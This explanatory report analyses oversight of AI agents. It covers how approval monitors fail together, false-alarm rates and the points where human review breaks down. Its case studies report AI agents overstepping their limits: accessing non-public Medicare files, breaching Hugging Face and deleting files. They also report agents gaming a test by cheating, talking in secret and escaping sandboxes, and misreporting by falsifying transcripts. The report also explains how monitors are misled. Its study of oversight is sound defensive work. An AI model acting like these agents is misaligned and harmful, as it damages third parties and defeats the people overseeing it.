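*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models made the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Zanolini tested twelve monitors that approve or reject payments, to find which of them an attacker could mislead together. Each monitor combined one of four small models with one source to check payments against: the supplier's invoice, the company's record of the supplier, or the supplier's website.

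False evidence reliably misled only the monitors that read the affected source, leading them to approve a fraudulent payment. Monitors that read the same document failed together even when they used different models, while those reading another source could still catch the fraud. The same pattern held for four larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though Zanolini hadn't specified that part of the study in advance.

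A payment system can therefore require approvals based on at least two sources, rather than a set number of votes. On new data, this rule wrongly stopped 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule, and was equally safe. But misleading text could also make the small models reject correct payments, whichever source they read. In one case, the only monitors that still approved had all read the same source. No rule for combining the twelve monitors could handle every attack in the study. Adding a simple program that compared the payment's details with the company's record solved this, because misleading text can't affect the comparison.

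The study is by a single author and uses invented payments, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the general point about shared sources applies to the migration. Three monitors that read the agent's notes will probably all miss its mistake about dates, whereas one that reads customers' original documents may catch it, even if it uses the same model as the agent. Some choices can't be checked this way because there is no independent record. For example, the company's files may not show whether two customers are the same person.

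### How false alarms add up

Even a monitor that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company runs 100 migrations of 200 actions each, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. Over 20,000 actions, that makes about 200 false alerts. If two of the runs contain one harmful action each and the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, it raises 1.6 real alerts on average. The share of alerts that are real is

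1.6 / (1.6 + 200) = 0.8%,

or about one in 126. If each alert takes three minutes to check, somebody spends ten hours on them.

Even a monitor that caught both harmful actions would still raise about 100 false alerts for every real one. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless action in 12,500. By the same calculation as for the agent's own errors, only about 13% of runs would have no false alerts, so pausing at every alert would needlessly stop the other 87%.

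The figure of two harmful runs in 100 is invented, but it isn't far from what Rahman and colleagues found. They found 65 unsafe actions, so at most 2.6% of the runs contained one.

People tend to stop reading alerts that are nearly always false, and the testers in Hyrax's account blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed Claude Code's permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

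### Fewer alerts

Claude Code's classifier checks actions in two stages to reduce false alarms. gu-log (2026), a summary of Anthropic's evaluation, reports that the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while both stages together wrongly flagged only 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real examples in which an agent had gone further than it should.

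A company can also monitor only irreversible actions, or raise one alert for a whole run instead of one for each action. The table applies these approaches to the same 100 migrations, two of which contain a harmful action:

| What the monitor judges | False alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 1% false alarms | 200 | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| Every action, Claude Code's first stage | 1,700 | 1.9 | 0.1% |
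| Every action, both stages | 80 | 1.7 | 2% |
| Irreversible actions only, 1% false alarms | 1.6 | 1.2 | 43% |
| The whole run, 5% false alarms | 4.9 | 1.6 | 25% |
| The whole run, at GLM-5.3's rates | 15.7 | 1.1 | 6% |

The row for irreversible actions is based on the assumption that they make up 0.8% of all actions, the share in Anthropic's usage data, and include three quarters of harmful actions, the share in Rahman and colleagues' audit. The monitor then judges 160 actions instead of 20,000. Its false-alarm rate would probably be higher on these, because harmless irreversible actions look more like harmful ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 7% of the alerts would be real, but somebody could read all 17 alerts in under an hour.

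The last two rows show how much a run-level monitor's usefulness depends on its accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, a quarter of its alerts would be real, but GLM-5.3 wrongly flagged 16% of the coding sessions in FeedbackTrace. The last row is only a rough guide, because the model was looking for decisions worth checking rather than harmful actions.

Run-level alerts may also leave the manager to search 200 steps for the cause, and they come too late if the monitor reads the run only at the end. If the monitor instead rereads a 20-hour run every hour, it has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, 64% of runs would have at least one false alarm if the checks were independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because each check rereads mostly the same record.

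For the migration, the manager could use both kinds of monitor. A monitor that checks single actions could block a suspicious billing switch or customer email before it goes through. Another could check the whole run for problems such as the shared folder, and alert her without stopping work that the agent can redo.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

A stronger model can also check the alerts before they reach a person. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the 200 false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. The manager then receives 10 false alerts and 1.4 real ones, so about one in eight is real. The stronger model reads only the actions that the first monitor flagged, so it can't catch the ones that monitor missed. It may also wrongly dismiss a real alert if it relies on the same misleading notes.

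Another approach is to hand the task to a stronger model when failure seems likely. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small, cheap model operating a computer. It compares the small model's internal activity with recordings from that model's earlier successes and failures, and estimates a higher risk the more the activity resembles the failures. This needs no extra model call while the small model is working, so the harness can check every step.

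After the handover, the small model becomes the monitor. Every three steps, it processes what the stronger model has done and generates its own next step. If the small model's internal activity then suggests failure, the harness discards the stronger model's next action and prompts the stronger model to reconsider with more effort. The harness can do this at most six times per task.

In tests on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer programs, the method paired a small model with Claude Opus 5 as the stronger model. With one version of Qwen 3.5 as the small model, the pair completed 73.7% of tasks at about 41 cents each, compared with 72.9% at about 51 cents each for Claude Opus 5 alone. With each of four small models, the method's success rate was 7 to 12 percentage points higher than when the same share of tasks was handed over at random.

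These results measure task success and cost, not harmful actions or human work. The monitoring after the handover also assumes that what is hard for the small model tends to be hard for the stronger one. That may often be true, but a stronger model can also fail in ways unlike any of the small model's recorded failures. Neither model has facts that only the manager knows, so a handover at three in the morning wouldn't settle whether the 400 self-employed customers are private or business.

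## Decisions that nobody reviews in time

An alert about the shared folder helps only if the manager reads it, understands that customers' records are exposed, and can close the folder before outsiders copy the records. Otherwise the company has an oversight gap, meaning a consequential decision that is not seen by anyone with the evidence, authority and time to change it.

A person has the evidence if what she sees lets her recognise the decision and its likely effect. She has the authority if she may change the decision and has a working way to do so. She has the time if she can act before the harm becomes permanent. Any one of these can be missing while the other two are in place:

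| What is missing | How it could happen in the migration |
|---|---|
| Evidence | At nine on Saturday, the manager reviews the billing switch. She can stop it and has all morning, but the agent's summary doesn't mention that it merged customers who share a name and address. |
| Authority | At eight, a colleague in billing sees that the test invoices are wrong. The switch is an hour away, but he can't pause the agent or reach the manager. |
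| Time | The manager gets an accurate alert about the password emails and can stop the run from her phone, but the agent sends them all within a minute. |

The same person has to meet all three conditions. When the test invoices are wrong, the colleague has the evidence and the manager has the authority, but the billing move still goes ahead because neither has both. If each condition held independently for 90% of consequential decisions, all three would hold for about 73%.

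Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that a person in the loop isn't a meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change has been made. The right evidence depends on who needs it. A developer may need the full log, while a customer with a wrong invoice needs to know what the agent did to her account and who can correct it.

### Gaps, errors and missing rules

Oversight gaps and errors can occur separately. If the agent's rule for merging customers happens to be right, it does no harm, but there is still a gap because nobody reviewed it. An error can also get through despite timely review. Suppose the manager sees the converted dates next to the original documents, has time to correct them, and wrongly decides that they look fine. She needs better information or more care, not an earlier alert. Habitual approval is a borderline case, because the evidence is on the screen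 but the person no longer takes it in.

A rule can be missing without leaving a gap in oversight. The manager's instructions don't mention the 400 self-employed customers, but there is no gap if the agent asks her about them on Friday. There can also be a gap when the rule is clear, if the agent loses it and nobody notices.

The decision that most needed review may also have come before the run. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where someone introduced its cause. A harmful action on Saturday night may result from permissions someone set too broadly on Friday.

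### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

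The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. On the Medicare portal, it read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody seems to have noticed the access at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had also failed to detect it.

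The delay had several parts, given here in Australian time:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The access, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's internal record | Its email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The email | Agency staff see it, 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Staff see the email | The agency takes the portal offline, 15 September | About 4 days |
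| The portal goes offline | The prime minister's office learns of the case, 19 September | 4 days |

Somebody at OpenAI could in principle have known on 19 June, because the later review relied on past runs. OpenAI could have stopped its own agent, but it lacked evidence at that point because nobody there was looking at what the agent did.

By August it was too late to prevent the access, but people could still limit how long the weakness in the portal stayed open. OpenAI now had the evidence, but only Services Australia had authority over the portal, and it lacked that evidence. OpenAI could have sent it in one message, but took at least 29 days to do so. The message went to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

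The portal stayed online for 88 days after the access, and OpenAI hadn't yet told the agency for 83 of them, so a faster response in Canberra could have shortened the delay by at most five days. The last row of the table mattered even less for the portal, which was already offline, but it affected how soon ministers could tell the public or look for similar cases.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Medicare agent acted without anyone noticing. People at OpenAI had seen several warning signs before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

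OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. It meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Agents began to look for ways to cheat, found a way to exchange messages, and eventually broke into Hugging Face for clues about how the test scored them. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

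| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents used a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions |
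| 7 July | Leaders of incident response weren't aware of how significant the message board was | The cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI didn't yet know of the attack | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence that linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had evidence of the damage and publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents responsible, but it did not yet know that they were its own.

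Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says it is judging in hindsight. That qualification is partly fair, because a test that asks agents to attack software will probably set off security alerts even when everything goes as planned.

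It is unclear whether the decision of 27 June was an oversight gap. The on-call staff had at least part of the evidence, and the attack was still two weeks away. If they also had the authority to stop the run, they reviewed it and misjudged it. But OpenAI says only that they "advised", and its new plan clarifies who may pause or end such activity, so their authority may have been uncertain.

The restart on 7 July fits the definition better. Responders had linked the message board to the evaluation ten days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't realize that the board existed and was important. They had the authority and time but lacked the evidence that others in the company already had.

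Nobody could have read every message as it appeared, even with full access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person more than 190 hours. The three investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of who knew what inside the company comes from OpenAI alone.

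OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is a judgement in hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if the team had responded differently than it did on 27 June. OpenAI therefore now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

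### A stop that didn't work

On 20 September another OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

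This is the clearest failure of authority among these cases. Somebody received the alert promptly, with hours of the run left, but the means of stopping it didn't work. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the run had stopped. A harness should check that the run has ended, and alert somebody again if it hasn't.

### The instruction to ask first

In early 2026, an agent reportedly deleted a user's email even though the user had told it to confirm first. The harness had shortened the agent's context, and the shortened version no longer contained the instruction.

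The user had delegated work on the mailbox but meant to supervise every consequential step through the confirmations. Once the instruction was gone, the agent stopped asking for confirmation. To the user, this would have looked the same as an agent that had nothing to ask. Only somebody who compared the summary with the original instructions could have noticed the loss earlier.

A long run gives the harness many chances to lose an instruction. Suppose it summarises the context ten times, and each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a particular instruction. The chance that the instruction survives all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%. A later summary can't restore a lost instruction, because the harness writes each summary from the previous one. OpenAI's long-running internal model also lost track of instructions, though the company doesn't attribute this to summaries.

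The harness can store the instructions separately and add them back, word for word, after each summary. This prevents the loss, but the agent could still ignore the instructions, so the harness also needs to block deletions until the user confirms them.

### Cases since October 2026

In November, law professor William Baude described how Claude had deleted his files while he was at lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he had asked it to update page numbers in old lecture notes. He returned to find a note from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He later recovered the files from Dropbox.

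Baude could have learned of the deletion as soon as it happened, but he found out only after lunch. The agent reported it honestly and prominently, but too late to prevent it. The backup made the damage temporary. The article also mentions that a Claude agent deleted a company database in nine seconds in April. Even someone watching would hardly have had time to understand the command and stop it.

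Another recent case is too uncertain to count. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* relays a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent deleted the finished edit of a reality show. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup, but didn't fully rule out AI involvement. Without a log showing who deleted the files, nobody can say whether an agent made a decision.

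### Where gaps recur

The cases support some common explanations of oversight gaps better than others:

| Where a gap can arise | What the cases establish | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Between an approved plan and its refinements | An agent with a harmless research task accessed non-public files | That the same happens under a detailed plan that a person has approved |
| At handoffs between agents | Agents passed each other tasks that no person had assigned | That ordinary handoffs between a planner and its workers hide decisions in the same way |
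| When the harness summarises the context | One agent reportedly lost an instruction to confirm first | How often this happens |
| In final reports that omit choices | None of these cases shows it | That the omissions found in tests also cause harm in real work |
| Between an alert and a person able to act | An email waited for 35 hours, and a failed stop let a run continue | How common such delays are outside OpenAI |

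**Plans and refinements.** A person asked to approve research on medical spending, with no further detail, would have had no reason to object. The risk came from how the agent chose to get the data. Fallbacks that drop a protection create the same problem, because the manager has approved the goal but not the new way of reaching it. The Medicare case doesn't show how much approving a detailed plan would have helped, because nobody had approved one.

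**Handoffs.** In the Hugging Face incident, one agent became a coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. METR found assignments that traced back to this coordinator in 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs. Somebody who read only one of these runs might see an agent do a small technical job but not learn what the job was for. These agents had no permission to work together, so the case is weak evidence about teams that a developer has set up. The evidence about those teams comes from tests, such as the HyperAgent run in which the planner overlooked the tester's remark that its output was "just an example".

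**Final reports.** Claude disclosed the deletion at once in Baude's case, which makes it a counterexample. Tests by Sun and colleagues show that agents can leave important choices out of their reports, but the tests don't connect these omissions to real damage. One reason may be that people discover harm more easily than omissions. If a report leaves out a choice and nothing visibly goes wrong, nobody has a reason to investigate.

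The full record of a run can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different records. Either way, a reviewer needs a record that the agent can't change.

The cases give their strongest evidence on alerts, because the dates and times show how long people took to act. They also show that adding alerts isn't enough. Before the restart on 7 July, the alerts had worked, but the people making the decision didn't know what they meant.

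All the well-documented cases come from one company, and two of them involve agents without normal safeguards. They are well documented partly because OpenAI and the Australian government published what they knew. Other companies may have fewer gaps, or may have disclosed less.

### Few incidents among many runs

One reply is that these failures are rare. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* adds that most aren't known to have caused real-world harm, and that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low failure rate produces many incidents.

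The reply could be right, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish that. If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be 10% over 300,000 runs but one in 100,000 over 3 billion. Both totals are compatible with what is public, since OpenAI's review alone covered billions of runs.

The number of incidents can be higher or lower than the number of oversight gaps. Some incidents were failed attempts, and people may have reviewed others in time. The count also leaves out gaps that nobody has discovered or that did no harm.

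The manager could also learn little about her migration from a rate over all runs, because most of them may be short tests in which an agent can't affect anything outside the test. She needs the rate among runs that last many hours, use live systems and let the agent take steps nobody can undo. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 do have a known total, and the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. But in these tests it couldn't complete the task any other way, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work either.

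Rare failures can matter when there are enough runs. A failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce 10,000 incidents over a billion runs. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

Collections of public reports have the same problem. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells security products for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The remaining figures here come second-hand from the Russian news outlet RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 with deleted data, and estimates that requiring human confirmation before irreversible actions would have prevented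 most of the 344 cases.

These figures can show what kinds of damage occur, but not how often, because the number of public reports depends on how many companies use agents, how many notice the damage and how many admit it. The estimate about confirmation also assumes that people would have recognised the dangerous actions, but the testers in Hyrax's account mostly didn't.

### What would reveal the rate

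To estimate a rate, a company has to look for gaps in runs that it chooses at random, including runs that seemed to go well. It also has to know how many gaps its reviewers miss. If they read n runs and find g with a gap, and they recognise a share r of such runs, the estimated rate is

g / (n × r).

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 long runs and find a gap in four of them. To measure r, the share of gaps that reviewers recognise, the company gives them logs with gaps it already knows about, and they recognise 80% of those gaps. The estimated share of runs with a gap is 4 / (1,000 × 0.8), or 0.5%.

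If reviewers find no gaps in 300 random runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, even if they never miss one. With no gaps found in n runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence range is roughly 3/n. For a company that has done only 100 migrations, all without a gap, the rate could therefore be as high as about 3%.

Reviewers also need to agree on what counts. For each consequential decision, a report could give these times:

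- when the agent made the decision and when it took effect
- when the harness first recorded evidence of it, and when a monitor raised an alert
- when a person first read that evidence
- when it reached somebody who could stop the action, and when the action stopped
- when the people affected learned of it

With these times, readers could see which condition failed and for how long. The times for the Medicare portal are largely known, but only because a senator asked for the documents.

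METR has proposed a different kind of report, an independent investigation of a single incident. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It would help explain why an incident happened, but companies would still need random samples to find out how often similar decisions go unreviewed.
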